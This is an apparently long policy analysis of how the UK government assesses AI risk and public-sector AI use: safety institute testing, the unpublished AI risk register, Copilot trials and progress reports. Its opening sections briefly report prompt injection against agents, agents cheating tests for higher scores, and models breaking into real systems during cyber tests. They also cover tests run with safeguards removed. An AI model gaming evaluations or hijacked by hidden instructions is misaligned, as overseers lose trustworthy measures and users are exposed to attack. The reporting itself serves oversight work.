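Government testers give a model a dangerous task and see how far it gets. They often switch off its safeguards first to learn what it could do for someone who had removed them. NIST says CAISI built a copy of a common office software suite for one set of tests and filled it with thousands of realistic files. CAISI then checked whether attackers could hijack an AI agent working there by hiding instructions in what the agent read.

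A success in testing is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a failure is of what it can't. Suppose a model fails a hacking task in all 20 attempts. Its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would fail 20 independent attempts about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A criminal who ran it 100 times would then almost certainly succeed at least once. Test results can also overstate a model's ability. CAISI has published research on AI agents that cheat in tests to get higher scores, so testers have to read what the model did as well as its result.

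#### Incident reports

Incidents reveal what happens outside planned tests, including in situations few testers would think to set up. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet.

Reports of this kind usually come from the company responsible, which decides what to look for and when to publish. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would require essential services and their key suppliers to report cyber incidents promptly, according to DSIT (2026). This would cover an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, but might not cover a model that misbehaved in its developer's own laboratory without causing disruption.

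#### Horizon scanning

DSIT uses a "Tech Surprise Matrix" to identify possible technological surprises and decide which matter most, and officials across government then agree how to respond. The risk DSIT has recorded here is that Britain might miss an "economically important" technology and lose an advantage. Officials looking for such technologies may overlook a dangerous development with little commercial value, such as a new way of removing a model's safeguards.

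#### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how to reduce that harm. It gives small countries without a testing institute much of the evidence that Britain has, and it shows where scientists disagree. It cannot include secret test results, and it takes months to write, so a minister who has to respond to a model released last week needs another source.

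Risk registers are supposed to bring all this evidence together. Each entry describes a risk, estimates its likelihood and impact, and names someone responsible for it. Britain has had a risk register for AI since 2023.

### The AI risk register that Britain promised

In autumn 2023, DSIT set up the Central AI Risk Function, a team of policy officials and AI experts that runs the government's AI risk register. According to a minister's answer from February 2024, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the team assesses risks, monitors those on the register and finds an owner for each one elsewhere in government. DSIT itself handles measures that cut across departments.

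Ministers intended the public to see the register. They promised a consultation in spring 2024 to check that it covered the full range of risks, and HTN reported that the register would be a "single source of truth" for regulators, departments and outside groups. When an MP asked how many risks it contained, the government gave no number but said that publication would begin that spring, according to Parallel Parliament.

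Parallel Parliament records that a minister confirmed in September, after the change of government, that the team was still maintaining the register. It also records a member of the House of Lords still asking in December whether and when the government would introduce the register promised in February. The government does not seem to have published it since, or to have held the consultation.

The team was also supposed to link its work to the National Risk Register, the public version of a secret assessment of the most serious emergencies Britain might face. For each acute risk, such as a pandemic or a power grid failure, the register gives a worst-case scenario and ratings for likelihood and impact, which emergency planners can use to prepare. Chronic risks are long-term problems without a single scenario of this kind.

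The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not commit himself when asked whether the next edition of the National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In his answer on Parallel Parliament, he said that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk, that the government's Chronic Risks Analysis also covers it, and that DSIT's own register covers "the full spectrum" of AI risks, including those to defence, the economy and society. The National Risk Register had already classed AI as chronic in August 2023, before the new team existed, so the link has made little visible difference.

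Britain has therefore published the following:

- descriptions of the team and its register, mostly in answers to members of Parliament
- short passages on AI in two general documents about national risks
- guidance for departments, the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, which encourages them to log their own AI risks and share the logs with the team

It has not published the AI risks in the register, their ratings or their owners. The register may still be useful. Officials can argue about an entry more frankly in private, and a full list of weaknesses would help an attacker. But outsiders cannot tell whether the register includes loss of control, whether anyone is responsible for that risk, or whether the risk's rating changed after the incidents of 2026.

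The National Risk Register shows that a government can publish a safe version of a secret assessment. An AI version could give each risk a one-line description, a broad rating, a responsible department and the date of the last review. Officials could leave out the details of any unfixed weakness.

### What cyber tests told ministers in 2026

AISI's cyber tests show most clearly what ministers can learn from testing. The institute builds simulated company networks and has AI models try to take them over. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network, without human help, in every run they completed.

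Ministers could learn from this that the best models had taken eight months to go from beating an easy test to beating the hardest one available, less time than many research grants take to produce a first result. They could also learn that the institute needed harder tests, because a test that the best models always pass cannot show which model is more capable or how fast they are improving.

The results do not show how often such an attack would succeed against a real company. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the December setup gave the models extra access at the start. A bank with a good security team would be harder to break into, but many small firms and local councils are probably less secure than the institute's hardest network.

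The government has responded by funding defence. Its October package included £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in essential infrastructure and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". HM Treasury mentioned AI-enabled threats in general but did not attribute either decision to a particular test. The institute's findings may well have influenced ministers, but ordinary cyberattacks on British companies and the incidents at AI developers may have done so too.

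### Access, pay and influence

Both the British and American institutes depend on companies to let them test unreleased models. A company that disliked a result could offer less time with its next model, or a weaker version of it, so an institute has a reason to be tactful. The law that British ministers once promised might not have ended this dependence. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, putting the institute on a statutory footing was meant to strengthen its "voluntary" work with developers.

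DSIT reports that the institute has access agreements with the major developers and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The institute also publishes alarming results, such as those from December, which is some evidence of independence. But OpenAI had already given both models its highest rating for cyber risk, so the institute was not contradicting the company. The number of models tested also doesn't show how many the institute saw before release, how long it had with each, or whether a developer ever refused access. The institute could publish this information without revealing any company's secrets.

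Pay is a problem because testers need the same skills as the people who build the models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but far below what leading AI companies offer. AISI says it has built a "unique structure within the government" that lets it work like a start-up. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some people will accept lower pay for work they think is important and for early access to the best models. But recruitment figures do not show how long staff stay. Testers who hope to join an AI company may also hesitate to criticise it.

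The institute describes its funding and computing resources as "substantial", and by international standards they are. Other institutes are more limited by small budgets. An institute with a few million pounds a year cannot test every important model for every danger. It would do better to specialise, for example in how models behave in its national language, and share results with the others. CAISI already has an agreement with its British counterpart.

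It is hardest to establish whether AISI's findings change policy. AISI is not a regulator, and the government set it up to inform decisions rather than make them. Companies may be more open with it because it cannot fine them, and its scientists can report a danger without having to decide what it would cost to prevent. But a minister can also read a worrying report and do nothing, without the public ever finding out.

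British ministers already have to answer reports from parliamentary committees, normally within two months. They could treat serious findings from the institute the same way, by publishing what they will do about each one or why they won't act. For a secret finding, they could reply to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified evidence.

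## Setting aims for AI in public services

Some governments set aims for their own use of AI in the same documents where they choose critical technologies. In its 2025 framework, the UK government gives four reasons for wanting an innovative public sector. New technology could improve public services and lower their cost. Public bodies that buy it early create demand for the firms that make it, and private companies may follow their example.

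These reasons can conflict:

- **Better services and lower costs.** If AI saves each worker in a benefits office an hour a day, the office can spend the time on difficult claims or employ fewer people. It cannot count the same hour as both.
- **Lower costs and domestic firms.** The cheapest tool to introduce is often an add-on from the large American company that already supplies the department's software.
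- **Domestic firms and in-house tools.** When officials build their own tools to save money, they take business from British companies that sell similar ones.
- **Early adoption and a good example.** An early customer has to accept that some products will fail, but a failure in policing or benefits could put other organisations off AI for years.

A ministry should therefore decide which reason matters most for each project before it compares tools.

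### Seven steps

Suppose a benefits office wants AI to summarise long letters from claimants. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the use.** Staff record how long they spend on the letters and how often they miss something important, so that they can measure any improvement.
2. **Assess the risk.** A summary that leaves out a disability could cost a claimant money, so this use needs more care than summarising staff meetings.
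3. **Buy or build.** The office compares commercial, in-house and non-AI options, and checks how easily it could change supplier later.
4. **Test.** Staff try the tool on old letters, including badly written ones, against a pass mark they set beforehand.
5. **Disclose.** The office publishes what the tool does and tells claimants how to ask for a person to check a decision.
6. **Evaluate.** Analysts compare time, errors and appeals in teams with and without the tool.
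7. **Stop or expand.** On a fixed date, a named official decides whether to keep the tool.

The UK government published a Generative AI Framework for officials in January 2024 and expanded it a year later into the *AI Playbook* (UK Government, 2025), which also covers other kinds of AI. Under its ten principles, officials should consider whether an older technology would work better, involve procurement staff from the start, test a product fully before using it and know how to close it down securely. People must validate any high-risk decision that AI influences. Officials cannot check each chatbot reply before it appears, so they have to provide human control at other stages, for example by testing the chatbot and reviewing users' complaints.

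Guidance on AI goes out of date quickly. The Playbook told officials that AI systems "currently lack reasoning and contextual awareness", which is no longer a reliable description of the best models. An official who trusted it could underestimate what a tool can do and what it might do wrong. The UK Government added a Data and AI Ethics Framework in January 2026 and planned an April update to the Playbook's advice on buying AI.

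In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and divided its AI responsibilities between departments. According to the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which writes the guidance, went to the culture department. Dunlop argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that this will make coordination harder. She points out that GDS struggled to change other departments when it was part of the Cabinet Office, so moving AI adoption to the Cabinet Office may not help much.

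### Stricter rules for high-impact uses

The United States has set firmer rules for the riskiest uses. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda in April 2025, one on using AI and one on buying it. A use is "high-impact" if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, ensure they can intervene and offer a way to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system or get a waiver from its chief AI officer.

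This test depends on the consequences of a decision, so it covers any tool that decides benefit claims, whether cheap or expensive. Its weak point is the phrase "principal basis". An agency could say that its staff make the decisions, even if they approve nearly everything the system recommends. Auditors could check that claim by counting how often staff overrule the system.

The memorandum on buying AI requires agencies to guard against depending on one supplier, and bars suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. The US AI Action Plan added a political condition that agencies should buy advanced language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". This condition is harder to test than accuracy, because people disagree about what counts as bias. The plan also calls for a shared procurement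 "toolbox" where agencies could choose among several models, which would make it easier to change supplier.

Other governments put more weight on accountability or legal rights. Since 2024 most Australian federal agencies have had to name an official accountable for AI and publish a statement on how they use it. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty for public bodies to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them.

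### What public registers cover

Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, British government departments and some of the public bodies they oversee must describe, on a public register, the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making. Progress was slow at first. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, complained that the register had only 33 records in January.

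UK government departments had published 161 records of AI tools by December 2026, according to a count by the technology firm KBY Technologies in *58% of the UK Government's New AI Tools Use Large Language Models*. Departments added 100 records in 2025 but only 38 in 2026, possibly because they cleared a backlog in 2025 or are now publishing late. Large language models power 22 of the 38 tools added in 2026, compared with 29 of the 100 added in 2025.

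American agencies publish a broader inventory of their AI uses, which listed more than 1,700 for 2024. The difference between the two countries' totals is a poor guide to which uses more AI, because the British register mainly covers tools that affect decisions. An assistant that drafts internal emails could appear in the American inventory but be outside the British register's scope.

Neither list is designed to record staff who use AI without permission. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 1,265 British civil servants by the think tank Re:State, in which 30% used AI at work. Of those, 59% sometimes used tools their department had not supplied, which is about 18% of everyone surveyed. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public-sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and the European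 Union, in which 68% had used generative AI at work. The surveys covered different groups, so neither gives a reliable rate for the British state as a whole. A department could estimate its own rate by surveying its staff anonymously and comparing the answers with its list of approved tools.

### The Humphrey tools

In January 2025 DSIT announced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants. They include Consult, which sorts replies to public consultations by theme; Parlex, which searches parliamentary debates; Minute, which transcribes meetings; and Redbox, a chatbot for working with documents.

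Consult has the most detailed published test result. It received an F1 score of 0.76, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test*. This score combines precision (the share of the tool's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were both 0.76, about a quarter of the labels Consult applied would be wrong, and it would miss about a quarter of the correct ones. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported that Consult's disagreements with a human reviewer had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes. A stable ranking is good enough for finding the most common concerns. It is less reassuring if one reply in 5,000 identifies a serious flaw in a policy, because missing that reply would barely change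 the ranking.

Officials estimated that AI could save 75,000 staff days a year on consultations, worth about £20 million (Think Digital Partners, 2025). In the same article, the digital government minister, Ian Murray, spoke of saving taxpayers "hundreds of thousands of pounds". The £20 million is the value of staff time, while Murray's figure may be what the government would stop paying contractors. If so, his figure is the better guide to any reduction in spending.

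There is less evidence for the other tools. The UK Government tested Minute with 400 users in 22 local authorities and published its code for other public bodies to use. It also ran five pilots of tools such as Parlex, which it said could save thousands of hours. Potential savings are a reason to run a pilot, but officials should be able to report afterwards how many hours people actually saved.

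Redbox shows how the last step can work. It had helped more than 5,000 officials, but the government's AI incubator retired its code in December 2025. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) reports that the Department for Business and Trade kept its own version, which it had spent two years adapting for sensitive documents, and renamed it DBT Assist. Both decisions may have been right, since a tool can be worth keeping in one department even if it isn't worth maintaining for all of them.

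### Two evaluations of the same assistant

The best-known British claim about time saved comes from the Government Digital Service (GDS) report *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). In the last three months of 2024, 12 organisations gave 20,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Near the end of the trial, GDS asked users how much time Copilot saved them each day, with answers ranging from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". GDS took the middle of each range, counted the top answer as 60 minutes, and calculated an average of 26 minutes a day.

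GDS received 7,115 replies, from about 36% of the staff with licences. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous month. The average saving across all licence holders was therefore probably less than 26 minutes, although counting the top answer as exactly an hour would have understated the savings of the heaviest users. The trial had no comparison group, and GDS warned readers to consider what self-reported savings mean in practice.

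The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial but studied its 1,000 licences more closely. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), it asked staff to keep a diary for one week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and estimating how long it would have taken without it. The department received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%. Volunteers had received about 70% of the licences and returned 82% of the diaries.

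The department then made two corrections. It counted time as lost if someone did not use Copilot's output, or if they did a task only because they had Copilot. The average saving fell from 1.6 hours per task to 0.8 for summarising research, and from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis. Image generation went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. The second correction is harsh, because a new task may be useful, but it includes work that most surveys miss.

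Across all the recorded tasks, the corrections more than halve the time saved, from nearly an hour per person per working day to about 25 minutes. That is close to the GDS figure, but the two results do not independently confirm each other. Both depend on people's own estimates, and in both about two-thirds of the staff with licences did not reply.

The department also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

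| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users were faster and more accurate at summarising. In the diaries, people thought Copilot also saved them 36 minutes on each data analysis task, but the observed users took four and a half minutes longer than the others and made more mistakes. They finished their slides sooner, but the slides would have needed correcting. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results.

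*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a field experiment with a control group. People who used generative AI to answer questions about documents scored 17% higher for quality and improved their completion time by 34%. On a data task, their quality fell by 12%, with no significant difference in time. AI helped most with the simpler questions.

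These trials tested older models. Current models are much better at analysing data, so a ministry should not rule out using them for that on this evidence. It should rerun the tests with current models, because people who misjudged the old tools may also misjudge the new ones.

The Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved by using Copilot had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on the question. Colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. Measuring only time saved also misses some benefits. Neurodiverse staff were more satisfied with Copilot than other staff were, and a user with a hearing disability no longer had to concentrate so hard in every meeting to avoid missing something.

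### Working through a claim of time saved

A ministry can turn minutes into money with the following formula:

net saving = staff × days × (minutes saved − minutes checking) × share of time put to use × value of a minute − licences

The officials' estimate for Consult values a staff day at £267, or about 60p a minute in a 7.4-hour working day. Copilot licences cost £4.90 to £18.10 a month, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. The table uses the higher price. Its cautious column assumes staff who did not answer the GDS survey saved half as much as those who did.

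| Term | Headline claim | Cautious version | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20,000 | 20,000 | Known |
| Working days a year | 220 | 220 | Standard estimate |
| Minutes saved per day | 26 | 18 | Self-reported, then adjusted |
| Minutes checking per day | 0 | 5 | Assumed |
| Share of time put to use | 100% | 50% | Assumed |
| Value of a minute | £0.60 | £0.60 | Derived from the Consult estimate |
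| Value of time | £68.6 million | £17.2 million | Calculated |
| Licences | £4.3 million | £4.3 million | List price |
| **Net saving** | **£64.3 million** | **£12.8 million** | Calculated |

The first column reproduces the GDS claim that users could save 13 days a year. The second uses the same survey but is a fifth as large. Most of the difference comes from checking time and the share of saved time that staff put to use. Officials usually leave out both, which amounts to assuming that checking takes no time and that staff use every minute saved. Some respondents may already have subtracted checking time from their answers, so evaluators should ask about it separately.

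Evidence on how people use the time they save is limited. The Australian Government's *Evaluation findings* on its Copilot trial reports that 40% of survey respondents said they had moved time to work such as planning or mentoring. In the British diaries and interviews, some staff described doing more strategic work or going to training, while others took a walk at lunchtime, which a finance ministry cannot count as a saving.

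The price of the licence matters less than critics sometimes suggest. With staff time valued at 60p a minute, even the most expensive licence justifies its price if it frees about 1.6 minutes of useful time per working day. But the time saved gives the ministry money to spend elsewhere only if it employs fewer people, pays contractors less or avoids hiring it would otherwise have done.

### What auditors and MPs found

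The same weaknesses affect the government's largest claim, that digital technology could bring productivity gains of £45 billion a year. Automating civil servants' routine work accounts for £36 billion of that, according to Civil Service World. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) called the £45 billion figure hype that confused and demoralised civil servants, and criticised the government's plan for digital services for having no overall measures of success.

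DSIT expected far smaller savings in its own budget. The National Audit Office reports that the department expected AI and automation to cost £1 million more than they saved in 2026/27, and to save £7 million in 2028/29. The £7 million was about 1.2% of the budget in question, and less than a quarter of the department's planned efficiency savings. A research ministry may have less routine work to automate than a tax office, but these figures are a better model for other departments than the £45 billion because they allow for the cost of investment.

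In its 2024 survey of government bodies, the National Audit Office found that AI was not yet widely used, although 70% of respondents were piloting or planning uses. It concluded that large benefits would probably require departments to change how they work and what staff they employ. Hill makes a similar point with the history of electric motors, which did little for American factories until managers rearranged the machines around them. In 2025, the Public Accounts Committee pointed to a more basic obstacle. An estimated 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated, and AI tools often cannot get good data from such systems.

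MPs on the science committee also worried about dependence on a few large suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the data company Palantir. The government agreed in October 2026 to write a strategy for reducing this dependence, but it neither committed to nor ruled out using a break clause in Palantir's contract for a health data platform, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

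Ministers also told the committee that they could not publish each department's annual spending on digital projects because their finance systems do not allow it. Without those figures, nobody can check whether the projects save the government money overall. Departments could start with AI alone, by recording what they spend on licences, staff time and contractors for each tool from the day its pilot begins.

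## How ministries report progress and how to check a report

Ministries usually report what they have done, because that is the easiest thing to count. A reader needs to know whether anything changed as a result. Evaluators therefore distinguish between three kinds of claim:

- **Activity.** Something the ministry did, such as holding a summit or launching a fund.
- **Output.** What the activity directly produced, such as a trained researcher or a tested AI model.
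- **Outcome.** A change in the world that followed, such as fewer successful cyberattacks.

Broadband illustrates the difference between an activity, an output and an outcome. In its February 2024 update on the Science and Technology Framework, the UK government reported that it had awarded over 20 contracts to connect hard-to-reach places, which is an activity. It also reported that 80% of premises could get a gigabit connection, which is an output. An outcome would be something that people or businesses could do better because of the connection.

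To credit a policy with an outcome, evaluators also have to estimate what would have happened without it. Liz Kendall (2025), then technology secretary, cited such an estimate in a December letter to the Commons science committee. In the six years after companies receive their first public research grant, their workforce grows by 21% and their turnover by 23% relative to similar companies without one. The comparison matters because many companies that win grants would have grown anyway. It is still imperfect because the winners may have had better ideas to begin with.

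### A checking procedure

Anyone with the old and new reports can check a ministry's claims in five steps:

1. **List the earlier promises.** Copy each one from the old report, with its date, amount and responsible body. Starting from the new report would miss any promise that the ministry has stopped mentioning.
2. **Match each promise to a result.** Record whether the ministry kept it, replaced it or dropped it, or whether nobody can tell.
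3. **Separate the stages of spending.** Ministers may announce money years before officials allocate it to a programme, award it and finally pay it out.
4. **Look for what has disappeared.** Search the rest of the report and related documents before concluding that work has stopped, because officials may have moved it under another heading.
5. **Classify the remaining claims.** Mark each as an activity, an output or an outcome.

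The broadband target passes this check. In 2024 the government aimed to reach 85% of premises by the end of 2025, and in June 2026 it reported 88%. That figure dates from a few months after the deadline, but the government very probably met its target.

Readers can also look for policies that work against the stated aim. In *What to make of DSIT's first year?*, written for the Campaign for Science and Engineering, Young (2024) welcomed the 2024 update because regular reports allow "clear accountability". But she pointed out that ministers had set bold targets for attracting foreign talent without mentioning that they had recently raised visa costs and health surcharges.

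### The 17 achievements of February 2024

The AI chapter of the 2024 update lists 17 things that the government had done in the previous year.

| Kind | Number | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 1 | AI Safety Summit |
| New body or network | 3 | AI Safety Institute; Central AI Risk Function; Responsible AI UK |
| Document | 5 | Regulation white paper; response to its consultation; guidance for developers on security and safety; draft skills framework; guidance for officials on generative AI |
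| Money or funded programme | 8 | Computing; research hubs; trustworthy AI and productivity research; doctoral training; scholarships; research on responsible AI; Manchester Prize; support for businesses adopting AI |

Some of the 17 items could go in more than one row, but none includes a measured effect. The closest thing to an outcome is in a separate box about the summit, where the government reported that leading AI companies had published their safety policies. Publishing them changed what the companies disclosed, but it does not show that they followed the policies.

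It would be unfair to expect much more after one year, because the AI Safety Institute was three months old and doctoral students take several years to finish. But ministers could have said what they would measure later. In the same document, they reported that schemes to support life sciences had attracted almost £382 million of private investment and created or protected around 1,400 jobs. They also promised to evaluate their actions and publish regular updates on the framework's "progress and impact" until 2030. They do not seem to have published a second update in this form.

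The largest sum in the AI chapter shows why readers should separate announcements from spending. The UK government listed over £1.5 billion for computing as an achievement, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh that it had announced in October 2023. A later spending review confirmed up to £750 million for the machine. In June 2026, more than two and a half years after the announcement, the government had not chosen a supplier and wrote that it would "soon" invite bids.

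#### More achievements than plans

Research Professional News' *Government defends its level of ambition following update to Science and Technology* found that the update listed more achievements than plans for the following year in eight of its ten sections, and for four of the five critical technologies. In response, the government defended its level of ambition.

The figures for the five technologies are easy to check:

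| Technology | Achievements | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 17 | 8 |
| Quantum technologies | 11 | 9 |
| Engineering biology | 9 | 5 |
| Future telecommunications | 9 | 4 |
| Semiconductors | 8 | 8 |

The finding is accurate, but it is weak evidence of low ambition, because a bullet point can describe a £2.5 billion programme or a roadshow. The plans for AI are also longer than the achievements. One plan covers money for regulators, a steering committee, new guidance and a request for regulators to publish their own plans. If officials had listed these separately, the chapter would have had 11 plans instead of eight, with no change in what the government intended to do.

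### What happened to the eight promises

The government made its eight promises for the 12 months to February 2025, but lost the general election in July 2024. New ministers are free to drop their predecessors' plans. A reader checking the promises fairly would therefore look at which were due before the election, and whether the new government explained what it would do with the others.

| Promise | What happened | Result |
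|---|---|---|
| Promote AI adoption through an AI Opportunity Forum | By 2026 the government was relying on "AI Champions" for each industry | Apparently replaced |
| Prepare for sudden advances through the AI Safety Institute | The institute survived, with a new name and more staff | Continued, with no end point |
| Publish an update on rules for highly capable AI by the end of 2024 | New ministers promised to consult on binding rules, but do not seem to have done so | Replaced by a stronger promise, then apparently stalled |
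| Help regulators, including with £10 million | Two funds for regulators appeared in later reports | Unclear |
| Support businesses with an advice hub, a guide to assurance and a skills framework | Later reports cover an online library of regulations, an assurance fund and free AI courses | Similar work continued |
| Expand responsible AI use in the public sector | Departments introduced more tools and guidance | Continued, with no end point |
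| Consult on a first AI risk register | No consultation seems to have taken place | Apparently not kept |
| Work on the AI summits in South Korea and France | Both took place, in May 2024 and February 2025 | Kept |

Only the last promise had a clear end point that the government plainly reached. The other seven did not necessarily fail. The institute, for example, has grown a good deal, but its task was to develop the "sociotechnical infrastructure" for understanding advanced AI. Nobody defined that term, so there is no way to tell whether the institute has finished.

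The change of government explains some of the results better than others. The promised update on highly capable AI was not due until the end of 2024, almost six months after the election. But in January 2025, according to SCL, the new government said it would "shortly" consult on binding rules of its own, and neither of its two main 2026 progress reports mentions this plan. Labour is responsible for the missing consultation because it renewed the promise.

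The previous government had more time to act on the risk register, which it had promised to start publishing before the election. By December 2024, new ministers were only "considering how best to engage the wider public", according to Parallel Parliament. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis confirmed that the register includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI, Parallel Parliament records.

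The money for regulators is hardest to trace. A 2024 answer on Parallel Parliament shows that ministers were still deciding how to distribute the promised £10 million. They expected to launch a fund that summer and allocate the money over two financial years. In January 2026 the UK government reported a £3.6 million AI Capability Fund and an £8.9 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund, but did not link either to the £10 million. Regulators received 36% of the promised amount if only the first fund counts, or 125% if both do.

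The second fund had shrunk to £7.8 million in the June report, partly because officials left out grants to a fire brigade and a council. They explained this in a footnote, which is good practice. A ministry could make its promises much easier to trace by giving each one a reference number and using it in every later report, even if the programme changes its name.

In March 2025 an MP asked whether DSIT would implement the 2023 framework's objectives by 2030. The minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *Science and Technology*, replied that the government was "committed to the Framework" and to using its ten policy levers. A month later DSIT published the new version, which Derby found is not geared towards a particular timeframe. Without one, it will be much harder to tell in 2030 whether the government achieved its aims.

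### The British reports of 2026

#### Counting completed actions

The January 2026 update on the AI Opportunities Action Plan is easier to check than the 2024 report. The plan has a fixed list of 50 actions, which the government tracks on a public dashboard, so officials cannot quietly leave out one that has gone badly. The government reported meeting 38 of the 50, which Lewis Silkin graded as "a solid C", or perhaps a B minus.

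The score has two weaknesses. The government scores its own work, and an action can count as met before the public sees any benefit. For example, ministers list the five AI Growth Zones, areas with faster planning and better power supplies for data centres, among the year's main achievements. But they also say the zones still have to move from "designation to delivery", and they do not expect several of them to be operating until 2028.

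The regulatory part of the plan has the same problem. MLex's *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026) lists funding for AI assurance, a consultation on a supervised testing scheme and more money for regulators, all of which are activities. By June the testing scheme, the AI Growth Lab, had begun giving advice on legal services, but the version with legal powers was not due until 2027.

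The measure of computing power is better because it has a starting point, a current value, a target and a date, so anyone can track progress. The UK government reported that Britain's AI computing capacity had grown from 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 to 21 in 2025 (one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second), and its target for 2030 is 420. However, this is still a measure of output, and it does not show whether researchers use the machines for anything valuable.

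The skills target is harder to follow because the government aims to train 10 million workers in AI by 2030 but reports the number of courses taken, which reached 1.7 million by June 2026. If each person had taken two courses, only 850,000 people would have been trained, or 8.5% of the target. Counting completed courses also measures an output rather than the outcome, which would be people doing their jobs better.

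#### Where safety went

The June 2026 update on the Digital and Technologies Sector Plan, a ten-year plan for growth, lists six AI achievements. Four concern computing and investment, one is a strategy for using AI in science, and one is a report on copyright. The February 2024 AI chapter began with the safety summit and the new institute. Someone who compared only these two chapters might conclude that the government had given up on AI safety.

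The rest of the June document gives a different picture. Under the adoption of new technologies, it lists work on AI assurance, including a roadmap, an innovation fund, a measurement centre and a group working to turn assurance into a profession. The introduction to the cyber security chapter mentions the institute's tests of powerful models, but it uses the institute's old name, the AI Safety Institute, which ministers had changed 16 months earlier. The chapter on regulation also mentions helping regulators to assess whether AI is safe.

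The January update has a section on safe and trusted AI. It reports the institute's staff numbers and model tests, ten peer-reviewed papers at NeurIPS (a leading AI conference), and the institute's leadership of an international network on measuring and evaluating AI.

The government has continued its safety work, but it reports that work mainly as a way to support adoption and cyber security, and it has no published target for the results. The June plan's five main metrics for 2035 cover businesses, investment, innovation, skills and foreign capital. Neither these metrics nor the AI milestones for 2030 cover safety, although engineering biology has a target for "responsible innovation". A growth plan can reasonably focus on growth, but then another document needs to set out what the government expects from safety research.

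The June metrics cannot yet show whether the plan is working, because the figures for economic output, turnover, employment, wages and patents are from 2024 and the government published the plan in June 2025. They are useful as a baseline for later comparisons.

#### Following the money

The June update variously describes nearly £4 billion of funding for critical technologies through UKRI, the research funder, as "allocated", "committed" and "invested". Only the first two words are accurate, because the money has to last until 2029/30 and UKRI cannot yet have spent most of it.

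The government also reported that AI companies had pledged "nearly £100 billion" since Labour took office. According to a footnote, officials based this figure on press releases, and the amounts listed there add up to £91.8 billion. The total includes £28.2 billion for AI Growth Zones, which the update also lists as a separate achievement, so adding the two figures would count that money twice.

In January the government reported a total of £68 billion, so pledges appear to have risen in the five months to June. The difference seems to come from the starting date, because the January figure counts pledges from January 2025, while the June figure also includes £24.3 billion from an investment summit in October 2024. Without that summit, the June total is £67.5 billion, and its most recent pledge dates from January 2026. The June footnote therefore contains no evidence of new pledges since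 the January report.

In a letter to MPs about the June update, the UK government said it had "delivered on the commitments set out in the sector plan". This is harder to verify than a count such as "38 of 50", because the update does not list the commitments beside their results and many of its targets run to 2030 or 2035. The engineering biology chapter is a better model because its footnotes show that funding rose to £643 million from two earlier commitments of £196 million and £184 million, and explain how officials calculated the increase.

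### Who answers for the result

In her December 2025 letter, Kendall wrote that each action in the plans for digital technologies and life sciences had "a single accountable owner bound by metrics and headline targets". This rule is sensible because departments that share a target can blame each other for missing it. But the June update does not name the owners, so only people inside government can use the rule to hold anyone responsible.

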